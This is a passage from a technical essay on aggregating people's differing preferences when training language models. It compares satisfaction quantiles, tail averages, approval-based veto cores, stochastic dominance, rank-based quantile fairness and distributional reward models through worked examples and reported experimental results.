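That is helpful when developers agree on who is better off than whom but not on by how much. But the usual problem with preference data is that each person may use the scale differently. Adding 10 to group C's scores alone changes the 10% quantiles from 1, 2 and 4 to 2, 6 and 4, so y wins instead of z. Multiplying group C's scores by ten also makes y win. Using the quantile requires that a 4 from one person mean the same as a 4 from another, and comparisons between responses can't establish that, so Chambers assumes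 comparable utilities from the start.

A developer could instead ask people directly which responses they find acceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues model each person as having their own threshold and approving every option whose score for them reaches it. The satisfied share is the share of people who approve. This avoids having to put different people's scores on the same scale, but it still counts a demanding person's approval the same as an easygoing person's.

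Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only kind of rule that meets four conditions. Whether the rule accepts an option depends only on people's approval of that option. The rule treats options alike if everyone is equally satisfied with them, and it treats all voters alike. An accepted option stays accepted if one more person approves it. Meeting the first condition is an advantage over pooled comparisons, where a change in group B's opinion of z reversed the order of x and y. However, the result covers only rules that accept or reject each option separately. If several responses pass, a developer still needs another rule, such as the highest average, to pick one.

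### A promise people can check

"At least 80% of people rate this answer 5 or higher" is easier to understand and to dispute than "the average rating is 5.40". *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) compares training methods on simulated populations of 12 and 100 users. It also reports the satisfaction of the worst-served user, because an average can hide users whom a method serves very poorly. Most of the methods leave at least one user with almost no satisfaction.

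But that measure depends entirely on one person. For 100 users, the 10% quantile is the eleventh-lowest score, so one unusual user has much less influence on it.

A promise about a share of people depends on accurately estimating who falls below the threshold. Group C's 15% fits within the 20% of people the promise doesn't cover. If group C were actually 21% of the population, y's 20% quantile would be 2 instead of 6, and z would be chosen. A small error in a group's estimated size changes an average only slightly, but it can change a quantile sharply. Low quantiles also take many raters to estimate.

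### People below the cut-off

The main objection to a quantile is that it ignores how badly people below the cut-off fare. Suppose a developer rewrites y so that groups A and B rate it 6.1 instead of 6, while group C rates it 0. This raises the 20% quantile from 6 to 6.1, although the average falls from 5.40 to 5.19 and the minimum from 2 to 0. At this quantile, any gain for everyone else, however small, can justify any loss to a group of up to 20%.

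A developer can add further requirements, such as that at least 80% of people reach 5 and at least 95% reach 2. Response y meets both, but the rewritten version fails the second. The second requirement limits how many people can fall below 2, but it doesn't protect the worst-off 5%.

The satisfied share is also the same whether dissatisfied people have scattered complaints or a shared objection. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues address this with a rule they call the disapproval veto core. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and they all prefer a large enough fraction of the available options to it. That fraction must exceed 1 minus the group's share of the population, so a bigger group needs to agree on fewer alternatives.

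Suppose people in the example approve of any response they rate at 5 or more. A majority approves of x. But groups B and C, which make up 40% of the population, both disapprove of x and prefer y and z to it. They can block x because y and z are two-thirds of the responses, more than the 60% a group of that size needs. Groups A and B can block z because they make up 85% of the population and both prefer y. This leaves only y, which group C can't block. With 15% of the population, it would have to prefer more than 85% of the responses to y, but it prefers only z.

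The researchers tested these rules on 319 cases from a dataset called CoVal, in which people ranked four AI-written responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 cases, accepting every response with majority approval let through at least one that a group could have blocked. With four responses, a group must include more than a quarter of the people to block one, even if all its members rank that response last.

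The veto core has the opposite weakness. In 52 cases, it accepted a response that fewer than half the people approved of. A modified version avoids both problems by comparing the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the response, rather than with the whole population. It guarantees majority approval and gives small groups about as much power as the original does.

### Averaging over the worst-off

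The tail average takes the mean satisfaction of the worst-off share q of people. For the worst-off 20% in the example, it includes all of group C and enough of the next-worst group to make up the other 5%. That gives

x: (0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.20 = 1.25,

y: (0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 6) / 0.20 = 3,

z: (0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.20 = 4.

So z wins, whereas y wins at the 20% quantile. If group C's rating of y fell from 2 to 0, y's tail average would fall from 3 to 1.5.

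The tail average equals the population average when q is 100% and approaches the minimum as q gets smaller. In the example, z has the highest tail average when q is below 30%, y when q is between 30% and about 78%, and x when q is above that. Even with group D included, z's tail average for the worst-off tenth is 3.96, well above the 1 that everyone would get from w.

Finance calls this measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Liu and colleagues give a formula that makes it easier to use in training. In terms of people's satisfaction u, the tail average is the highest value, over all possible cut-offs η, of

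η − (1/q) × the average of max(η − u, 0).

For y, the best cut-off is 6, its 20% quantile. Group C falls 4 short of that, so the result is 6 − (0.15 × 4) / 0.20, or 3. Training can adjust the cut-off and the policy together, without first sorting everyone by satisfaction.

The tail average lacks some of the quantile's advantages. It depends on the distances between scores, so raising everyone's scores to the fourth power would make y win at 20%. A small group can also greatly lower a response's tail average by exaggerating.

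The closest large-scale use of this idea is in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Ordinary training favors typical users. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes minimizing the average loss in the upper tail, called the superquantile, to help unusual users without making the service worse for typical ones. In a toy problem in *Superquantiles at Work* (2022), data from five devices follow two trends. Giving every device equal weight produces the ordinary best-fit line for all the data, while the superquantile method finds a compromise between the trends.

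*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) reports that on standard benchmarks the method had about the same average error as existing methods and lower error on the devices with the largest errors. This result is encouraging, but these models predict recorded data, so every device's error is on a common scale, unlike satisfaction inferred from comparisons.

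### Why one reward score is not enough

The simplest way to train a policy on a quantile would be to use each response's 20% quantile as its reward and leave the rest of training unchanged. But this calculates a separate quantile for each prompt, so it doesn't show whether the same people are dissatisfied every time.

Suppose the policy's answer to every prompt gives 85% of people a satisfaction score of 6 and the other 15% a score of 2. The reward is always 6. Over many prompts, everyone averages about 5.4 if different people are dissatisfied each time, but if the same people are dissatisfied each time, they average 2.

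To detect whether the losses rotate or always fall on the same 15% of people, the developer has to average each person's satisfaction over prompts before taking the quantile across people. The 10% quantile is then 5.4 when the losses rotate and 2 when they don't. But the 20% quantile is 5.4 when they rotate and 6 when they don't, so a quantile above the size of the losing group favors concentrating the losses on that group. The tail average of the worst-off 20% avoids this problem, since it is 5.4 with rotation and 3 without.

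To calculate personal averages, a developer must estimate how satisfied each person, or each type of person, is across many prompts. A single score for each response doesn't contain that information. Like the group averages in MaxMin-RLHF, personal averages can hide poor answers on one subject, so the developer may also want some limits for individual prompts.

Using a quantile as the reward also undervalues policies that mix responses. Suppose response a is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half, and the reverse is true of response b. At the 25% quantile, both score 0. A policy that gives each response half the time is worth an average of 0.5 to everyone, so its 25% quantile is 0.5. But training on the quantile scores of individual responses would favor a response worth 0.1 to everyone.

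Using the median leads to the opposite error. Both a and b score 1, so alternating between them appears to be worth 1, although everybody gets 0.5.

The average rule doesn't have this problem because averaging over people first gives the same result as averaging over responses first. A policy's average satisfaction is therefore the average of its responses' scores. For a quantile, the order matters, so the developer has to evaluate the whole policy at each step of training, as MaxMin-RLHF does to find the worst-off group.

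The order matters for the tail average too, but the error can go only one way. When we use each person's average satisfaction, a mixture of two policies always has a tail average at least as high as the corresponding mixture of their tail averages. With enough data and fully adjustable probabilities, this means that small improvements to the policy can't get stuck at one that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall. They can get stuck this way when the goal is to raise a quantile. In the last example, always giving a and always giving b both have a median of 1, but a policy halfway between them has a median of only 0.5.

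### Improvement at every quantile

A developer can avoid choosing one cut-off by looking for responses that are better at every cut-off. Response a stochastically dominates response b if every quantile of a is at least as high as the same quantile of b. Equivalently, at every threshold, at least as many people are satisfied with a as with b. Caragiannis and colleagues prove the same equivalence for one person comparing two lotteries.

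Dominance leaves many pairs of responses unranked, a drawback that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. In the example, each response ranks highest at some quantile, so none dominates another. If group C rated y at 4 instead of 2, y would dominate z, because everyone would like y at least as much as z.

But dominance doesn't require that. Suppose response a gives the first half of the population a satisfaction of 8 and the second half 3, while b gives them 4 and 9. The lower level rises from 3 to 4 and the higher one from 8 to 9, so b dominates a. Yet switching from a to b cuts the first half's satisfaction from 8 to 4.

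*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying dominance to each rater separately. Each rater ranks a set of possible outputs. A new policy dominates the old one for a rater if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits that rater's ranking. The method moves probability from one output to another only if no rater ranks the receiving output lower. It goes through the raters in random order, moving some probability to each rater's favorite output from outputs that all the raters like less. It then trains the policy to match the new probabilities.

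If no rater's expected reward falls, then the average, the minimum and every quantile of those rewards cannot fall either. The same is true of any other measure of social welfare that never falls when individuals do better. This guarantee requires only rankings, so nobody has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

The dominance requirement can prevent the method from changing the policy at all. Groups A, B and C each have a different favorite among x, y and z, and no group's favorite may become less likely. Since none of the three probabilities can fall and they must add up to 1, the policy has to stay as it was. If the original policy gives x, A's favorite, 90% of the time, the method cannot make B's and C's favorites more likely.

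The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that moves across a flat space to a goal. Two simulated raters both preferred short routes, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain gray areas. The table compares the method with one that maximizes a weighted combination of the raters' true rewards and one that learns from head-to-head comparisons (self-play). It shows the change in each rater's average reward, in standard deviations of the reward under the original policy. It also shows how many of 100 new routes could each be matched with a different one of 100 original routes that the rater liked less.

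| Method | Change for rater 1 | Change for rater 2 | Pairs for rater 1 | Pairs for rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | +1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | 100% | 98.8% |

Only the dominance method raised the average reward for both raters, but the first rater gained much less than with self-play. The test used no language model and only two raters, who agreed on part of the goal. With thousands of raters, there may be few pairs of outputs in which one could replace the other without anyone objecting.

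### Quantiles over a model's outputs

Several recent methods for language models also use quantiles or tail averages, but they rank the model's outputs instead of people. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a developer request improvements at any quantile of the rewards a model's outputs receive, in order to prevent rare but very bad outputs such as insecure code. Liu and colleagues maximize the average reward of the worst share of responses to each prompt, and train one model that lets users choose the size of that share. Chittepu and colleagues use stochastic dominance to make a model's outputs less harmful than a reference model's.

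These methods can fully meet their objective while a minority does badly. Suppose the reward is average satisfaction and the policy always answers with x. Every output has a reward of 6.05, so every quantile over outputs is also 6.05, but the 10% quantile over people is 1. Averaging hid group C's dissatisfaction before the method ranked the outputs.

*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) comes closer to individual satisfaction. Its system sends each of a user's requests to one of several language models, keeping costs low while ensuring that, with high probability, at least a chosen share of the responses satisfy that user. The guarantee covers one person's answers over time, so with a 90% target, for example, that person can expect at most one unsatisfactory answer in ten.

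Combining everyone's answers into a single success rate would lose that protection, because an 85% success rate could mean that the system fails every user 15% of the time or that it fails the same 15% of users every time.

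## A guaranteed rank in each person's own ordering

The average rule, the max-min rule and the satisfaction quantile all need scores that are comparable between people, which choice data don't provide. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem by replacing each person's satisfaction with a rank, which is the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes no better than the chosen one. A policy meets the paper's standard of quantile fairness at level q if its rank is at least q for every person. Doubling someone's scores, or adding 10 to all of them, doesn't change how that person orders the policies, so it can't change the result.

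### Policies as points in a shape

A policy can mix responses in any proportions, so there are infinitely many policies, and Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting its members. With three responses, every policy is a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies that always give x, always give y and always give z, and the center is the policy that gives each a third of the time. A person's average satisfaction changes at a steady rate across the triangle, so the policies they like equally well lie on a straight line.

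In the example with groups A, B and C, always giving y is worth 6 to group A, the same as a mixture of 40% x and 60% z. The line from y's corner to that mixture has 40% of the triangle's area on the side group A likes less, so always giving y has a rank of 40% for group A. Its rank is 33% for group C, and 100% for group B because y is group B's favorite.

Nobody has to compare group A's 6 with group C's 2, but the distances between scores within each group still matter. If group A rated y at 7.5 instead of 6, its ranking of the three responses would stay the same, but y's rank among all policies would rise from 40% to 70%. Alamdari and colleagues therefore assume that the developer knows each person's rewards accurately, apart from their unit and zero point. Caragiannis and colleagues need only rankings, because in their model each person judges a lottery over responses by a single response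 in it. For example, someone who ranks a above b above c, and whose personal quantile is 25%, judges a lottery with chances of 25%, 50% and 25% as if it were b.

In a task with several steps, each action affects what happens next, so Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often the system is in each state and takes each action there. These frequencies must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves. The lists of frequencies that meet these conditions form a many-sided shape called the occupancy polytope. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the geometry works as it does in the triangle.

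### From dividing goods to choosing policies

The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to divide goods that can't be split. Each of n people compares their bundle with a random one that contains each good with probability 1/n. A bundle is fair at level q if its owner finds it at least as good as the random one with probability q or more. Put another way, each person may veto the same number of possible divisions, and the question is how many vetoes each can have before they could together rule out every division.

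Suppose three people share two goods, and each wants at least one good but doesn't care which. At least one person must get nothing. A random bundle, which includes each good with probability 1/3, is empty with probability (2/3)², or 4/9, so no level above 4/9 can be guaranteed to everyone. With n people and n − 1 goods, the limit is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which falls toward 1/e, or about 36.8%, as n grows.

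Proving that some fixed level is always possible is harder. Babichenko and colleagues prove that 1/(2e), or 18.4%, is possible if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture holds. This unproven conjecture concerns how many sets a collection can contain before some of them must be disjoint. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raises the conditional figure to 1/e, which matches the upper limit. It also proves a result that doesn't depend on the conjecture, but that result uses a much smaller random bundle, which contains each good with a probability of only 1/(250n).

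Policies are easier to work with than goods because they can be mixed in any proportions. Alamdari and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that some policy has a rank of at least 1/e for everyone, no matter how many people there are or what they want.

### Why such a policy always exists

The proof uses the centroid, or balance point, of the occupancy polytope. In 1960, Branko Grünbaum published an inequality showing that any flat cut through the centroid of a d-dimensional convex body leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side. This fraction is 4/9 for a triangle and falls toward 1/e as d grows.

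For any one person, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form a flat cut through the centroid, and all the policies that person likes less are on one side. That side contains at least 1/e of the volume, so the centroid's rank is at least 36.8% in every person's ordering.

The result puts the policy in everyone's top 63.2%, not the top 36.8%, because up to 63.2% of policies may be better. Alamdari and colleagues' definition misleadingly describes the policy as being in each person's "top q-fraction", although their formula requires it to be at least as good as a fraction q of policies.

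No higher guarantee holds in every case. Suppose there are three actions and three people, and each person dislikes a different action and is indifferent between the other two. The policy that takes each action a third of the time is at least as good, for each person, as every policy that takes the disliked action a third of the time or more. Within the triangle of all policies, those policies form a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long, so they make up (2/3)², or 4/9, of the area. Any other policy takes some action more than a third of the time, so its rank is below 4/9 for the person who dislikes that action.

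In the version of this example published by Alamdari and colleagues, each person likes, rather than dislikes, a different action. The equal mixture then has a rank of 5/9 for everyone, so the example doesn't show that the guarantee is tight. Changing "likes" to "dislikes" fixes the example, and the theorem still holds.

The centroid depends only on which policies are available, so a developer could meet the 36.8% guarantee without knowing anyone's preferences. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the centroid can be a poor choice for this reason, and they look for the policy with the highest guarantee instead.

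### Finding the highest guarantee

The algorithm is a binary search. It starts with a rank, such as 50%, and calculates how satisfied each person must be to reach it. In the running example, the required satisfaction is 6.26 for group A, 4.00 for group B and 2.27 for group C. The algorithm then uses linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to check whether any policy meets all the requirements. Giving each response a third of the time meets them, so the algorithm tries a higher rank. No policy works at 60%, so it tries a lower one, and it keeps halving the range until it reaches the highest possible rank, 52.7%.

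| Policy | Rank for A | Rank for B | Rank for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always y | 40% | 100% | 33% |
| Always z | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Each response a third of the time | 53% | 50% | 54% |
| Highest guaranteed rank (33% x, 35% y, 32% z) | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Highest average rank (38% x, 62% y) | 77% | 71% | 13% |

This is the max-min rule applied to ranks instead of satisfaction, so the sizes of the groups have no effect. The winning policy is barely different from choosing at random. Compared with always giving y, it raises the satisfaction of groups A and C by about 0.3 each and lowers group B's by almost 2. When several policies have the same highest guarantee, the algorithm picks the one with the largest total satisfaction, so it still needs a common scale, but only to break ties.

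A developer can also fix a rank and maximize the number of people whose orderings place the policy at or above it. This is the satisfied share from the previous section, with ranks in place of scores. At a required rank of 70%, the policy in the last row of the table satisfies groups A and B, which make up 85% of people, and no policy satisfies all three groups.

If the required rank is 36.8% or lower, the binary search efficiently finds a policy that satisfies everyone. Higher requirements can make the problem much harder. At 100%, people approve only of their own best policies, and the rule becomes plurality voting. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a policy whose number of approvals is within a factor of roughly √n of the maximum. They also prove that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for any required rank above 7/8. In practice,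 they use mixed-integer programming with one yes-or-no variable per person, which took less than ten minutes in tests with up to ten people.

Borda count extends to this setting by scoring each policy by the sum of everyone's ranks for it. The policy in the last row of the table has the highest average rank, 66%, but its rank for group C is 13%. A policy with a rank of at least q for each of n people has a total of at least qn, and no total can exceed n. A quantile-fair policy therefore achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score. Whether the highest score can be found efficiently is an open question.

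### Veto power in proportion to size

None of these rules ensures that a group's influence matches its size. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, is designed to ensure this. It works like the disapproval veto core in the previous section, but without the approval votes. A group with a share s of the population can block a policy if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the policies to it.

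If everyone in a group has the same preferences, the core guarantees the group a rank at least equal to its share of the population. In the example, that is 60% for group A, 25% for group B and 15% for group C. Group A can therefore block the policy with the highest guaranteed rank, because it prefers 47% of policies to that one and blocking takes a little over 40%. Group C can block the policy with the highest average rank, because it prefers 87% of policies to that one and blocking takes a little over 85%.

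To find a policy in the core, meaning one that no group can block, Alamdari and colleagues let each of n people in turn remove the policies they like least, up to about 1/n of the total volume. Any policy that remains is in the core, within a small margin of error. This gives little protection to people with unusual preferences. In a group of a thousand, a person whom nobody agrees with is guaranteed a rank of only 0.1%, compared with 36.8% under quantile fairness.

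### The warehouse simulation

Alamdari and colleagues compared these rules in a simulation in which a system protects five warehouses but can inspect only one at a time. Each warehouse is in a normal state, a risky state or the middle of an incident, and inspection returns it to normal. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when they have incidents. The researchers also multiplied each person's losses by a random factor, so some people's rewards had a much larger scale than others'. They estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies.

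The table shows averages over ten versions of the simulation. The Gini index measures inequality and is zero when everyone does equally well. Higher Nash welfare is better. Both measures use rewards rescaled so that each person's worst policy scores 0 and best policy scores 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
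| Max-min reward | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Most people at rank 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Most people at rank 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest guaranteed rank | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the highest guaranteed rank and Borda count did about equally well. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the highest guaranteed rank produced less inequality than Borda count but also lower Nash welfare. The difference in Nash welfare (0.033) could be due to chance, since it is only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two averages (0.023 and 0.026).

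The poor results for the average and max-min rules show the danger of averaging arbitrary scales, but not that ranks are better than sensible rescaling. Both rules used the original rewards, including the random factors, but the researchers judged the outcomes on the rescaled ones. If one person's losses really were ten times as large as another's, the average rule would correctly give them more weight. If the factors meant nothing, a developer could have rescaled the rewards before averaging them, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison.

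### When most policies are gibberish

Measuring ranks by volume treats every policy as equally relevant. This is reasonable when choosing among a few sensible actions, but a language model can produce any sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Suppose we add just ten gibberish responses to the running example, which everyone rates at 0, and nobody's opinion of x, y or z changes. Most of the possible policies now produce gibberish most of the time. For group C, which likes x least of the three original responses, the rank of always giving x rises from 0% to 92%, and the rank of always giving y rises from 33% to 99.9%.

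If each person ranked all possible token sequences, any fluent answer would rank near 100% for everyone, including people who strongly object to it, so a guarantee of 36.8% would be almost meaningless. The differences people care about would all lie in a tiny range near the top, where estimates from random policies couldn't detect them.

### Ranking against a reference model

An obvious fix is to compare each response with what the reference model would write. A response's rank for a person is the probability that the reference model writes something the person likes no more than that response. If the reference model gives x, y and z equally often, y has ranks of 67%, 100% and 67% for groups A, B and C. Its lowest rank is 67%, compared with 33% for both x and z, so y wins. The average ranks are 73% for x, 75% for y and 52% for z. These are the Borda scores from pooled comparisons, rescaled.

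This removes the gibberish but makes the result depend on how often the reference model gives each response. A common response gets a high rank whether or not anyone likes it. If the model gives z 90% of the time and x and y 5% each, z has a rank of at least 90% for everyone, because the rank counts every response that is no better than z, including z itself. The lowest rank in anyone's ordering is 5% for x and 10% for y, so z now wins.

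The 1/e guarantee also no longer holds when we rank single responses. If a reference model gives 100 responses equally often, and each of 100 people ranks a different one last, every response has a rank of 1% for somebody. Grünbaum's inequality doesn't help here because it depends on mixing responses and measuring the mixtures by volume.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) use this kind of comparison for the proportional veto core. They want to find a statement that a divided population can accept, and they measure a set of statements by how often a language model produces them. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. A minority larger than 1% of the population can block the insult, because its members all prefer the neutral summaries. If the model wrote insults 99% of the time, a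 small minority could not block them. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the distribution of statements must be broadly acceptable to voters. In their experiments, they ask the language model to answer from the perspective of randomly chosen voters.

Their algorithm draws a sample of statements and then repeatedly picks a random voter, who deletes the statement they like least, until one remains. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it can be large. For a 95% chance of finding a statement that no group can block, with a margin of 0.1 in the blocking condition, the formula requires about 10,800 statements. The first voter would have to pick their least favorite from all of them, and if voters only compared statements in pairs, the whole process would take about 58 million comparisons. However, the formula covers the worst case. In tests with voters simulated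 by ChatGPT, the method found good statements using only a small part of the population and of the possible statements.

Ranking against a reference model has also been used in ordinary training for a different reason, to simplify a calculation. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Computing exact probabilities for the best policy under the standard objective requires dividing by a constant that is normally very hard to estimate. Methods such as DPO avoid the constant by comparing pairs of responses. With the new rewards, the constant is exactly β × (exp(1/β) − 1), because they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were. The model can then learn from individually scored responses.

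At β = 0.1, the best policy makes a response more likely if its rank is above about 77% and less likely otherwise. The best response becomes only about ten times as likely as before, no matter how far its original reward exceeded the rest. In a test on programming problems, the trained model passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The method requires generating and scoring reference responses for every prompt before training, and using more reference responses improves the results.

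Matrenok and colleagues rank responses by a single reward model and don't combine different people's preferences. If that model was trained on comparisons pooled across people, their disagreement is lost before the ranking begins. To protect groups, a developer would need a reward model for each one, and would have to rank every response under each model and then choose between the average and the lowest rank.

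### What ranks leave out

A response's rank within one prompt doesn't reflect how much that prompt matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models tested on three prompts. The first model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second improves the style of its answers to the other two, which is worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best model if it uses only which response won.

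Ranking whole policies avoids this problem if the developer knows each person's rewards. The medical error lowers the person's total reward by 100, so policies that make it rank far below policies that write a few clumsy sentences. Ranking responses one prompt at a time, as Matrenok and colleagues do, loses the information about how much each error matters. A medical correction and a change in style count the same if each moves an answer from the middle of the reference model's range to the top.

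Whitfill and Slocum measured preference intensity directly by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. The labelers said giving an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response.

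Ranks, by contrast, treat everyone as having the same amount at stake, however the developer calculates them. Suppose group C's scores in the running example were ten times larger because the answer affected its members' health, while the other groups cared only about style. Every rank and the chosen policy would stay the same. Willingness to pay, as Whitfill and Slocum use it, doesn't show who has more at stake either. They aim to capture one developer's preferences, not to weigh people against each other, and they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which removes differences in overall stakes. Without that division, people with more money would count for more.

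## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which can't distinguish a response everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. A distributional reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In principle, a developer could calculate an average, a satisfaction quantile or a tail average from the same prediction, but whether that works depends on what the distribution describes.

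The spread of predicted scores for response x in the running example might reflect differences between people, since group A rates x at 9, group B at 2 and group C at 1. It might reflect one rater's inconsistency, if the same member of group B would rate x at 2 today and 4 tomorrow. It might reflect the model's uncertainty, if the model has seen few responses like x and more data would change its estimate. Or it might reflect differences between criteria, if one person gives x a 9 for accuracy and a 3 for tone.

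Differences between people, a rater's inconsistency, the model's uncertainty and the use of several criteria can all produce the same predicted distribution of scores. The rules in the earlier sections need the differences between people. Inconsistency should be averaged out, uncertainty calls for more data, and the criteria have to be weighed against each other.

### Distributional preference learning

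Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. It uses ordinary comparisons and comes in two versions.

The mean-and-variance version predicts two numbers for each response, a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), which describe a bell curve of possible scores. To predict a comparison, the model in effect draws one score from each response's curve and chooses the response with the higher score. The chance that a beats b is then

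Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training minimizes the average of −log of this probability over the recorded winners.

The categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores (ten in the experiments, from 0 to 1). The chance that a beats b is the probability that a's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Training again minimizes −log of the winner's predicted chance of winning. This version can describe two groups with opposing preferences, which a single bell curve can't.

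Comparisons contain no scores, but they can still give some information about spread. In the running example, y seems much stronger than z because it beats z 85% of the time, yet x wins exactly 60% of its comparisons against each of them. A Bradley–Terry model can't fit this pattern, but the mean-and-variance model can come very close by giving x a wide spread. For instance, x could have a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 100, while y and z have means of 1.47 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. The model then predicts that x beats y and z about 60% of the time each, and that y beats z about 85% of the time. This fit correctly gives the widest spread to x, the most divisive response, and its means put the responses in the same order as their true average satisfaction.

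The rest of the distribution is much less certain. If we change y's standard deviation to 1.41 and z's to 0, the predicted shares stay the same. But y has the highest 10% quantile when the two spreads are equal, and z has it after this change. The comparisons fit both versions equally well, so a developer can't use them to choose a response by that quantile.

A single pair cannot show which of its responses is the divisive one, because the formula contains only the sum of the two squared spreads. In the college-admissions example, a low quantile counts against the answer with Pell Grant information if the model gives that answer the wide spread, and favors it if the model gives the wide spread to the answer without the information. Only comparisons with other responses can show which answer is divisive.

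The spread of predicted scores combines all sources of inconsistency in the comparisons, including differences between people, inconsistent raters and conflicting criteria. It doesn't include the model's own uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the predicted distribution doesn't have to narrow to a single score even with unlimited data.

They also measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

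r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response's distribution).

An r² of 1 means the response accounts for all the variation in scores. In the running example, the true mean scores of 6.05, 5.40 and 4.00 have a variance of 0.73, and the average variance within a response is 5.06. So r² is 0.13, and 87% of the variation comes from who is judging.

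A distributional model is most useful when some responses are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every response, and a mild further condition holds, the standard fit already ranks responses by average satisfaction.

A simulation illustrates the other case, using responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's satisfaction equals the response's number. From 0.8 upward, satisfaction is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average still equals the number. These divisive responses have the highest averages but win only about half their comparisons, so the standard fit gives them middling scores. The distributional model predicts a wide spread of scores for them.

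### A test with two labeling standards

The main experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its prompts for the two standards differed so much that a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63% of the time when both applied the same standard.

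They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one, and they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

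| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
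| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring responses by the 1% quantile of the predicted distribution. With the mean score, both distributional models did slightly worse than the standard one. Harmful responses tended to score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their distributions were wide and their 1% quantiles were low. The categorical model scored the harmful response higher in 60 of 187 cases with the mean and 25 with the quantile, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance model did so in 38 cases with the quantile, which is close enough to 47 that the difference could be chance.

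The conflict also lowered r². For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give such different values for the same data, r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring the amount of disagreement in one. The values may differ because training rewarded the categorical model for spreading out its predictions.

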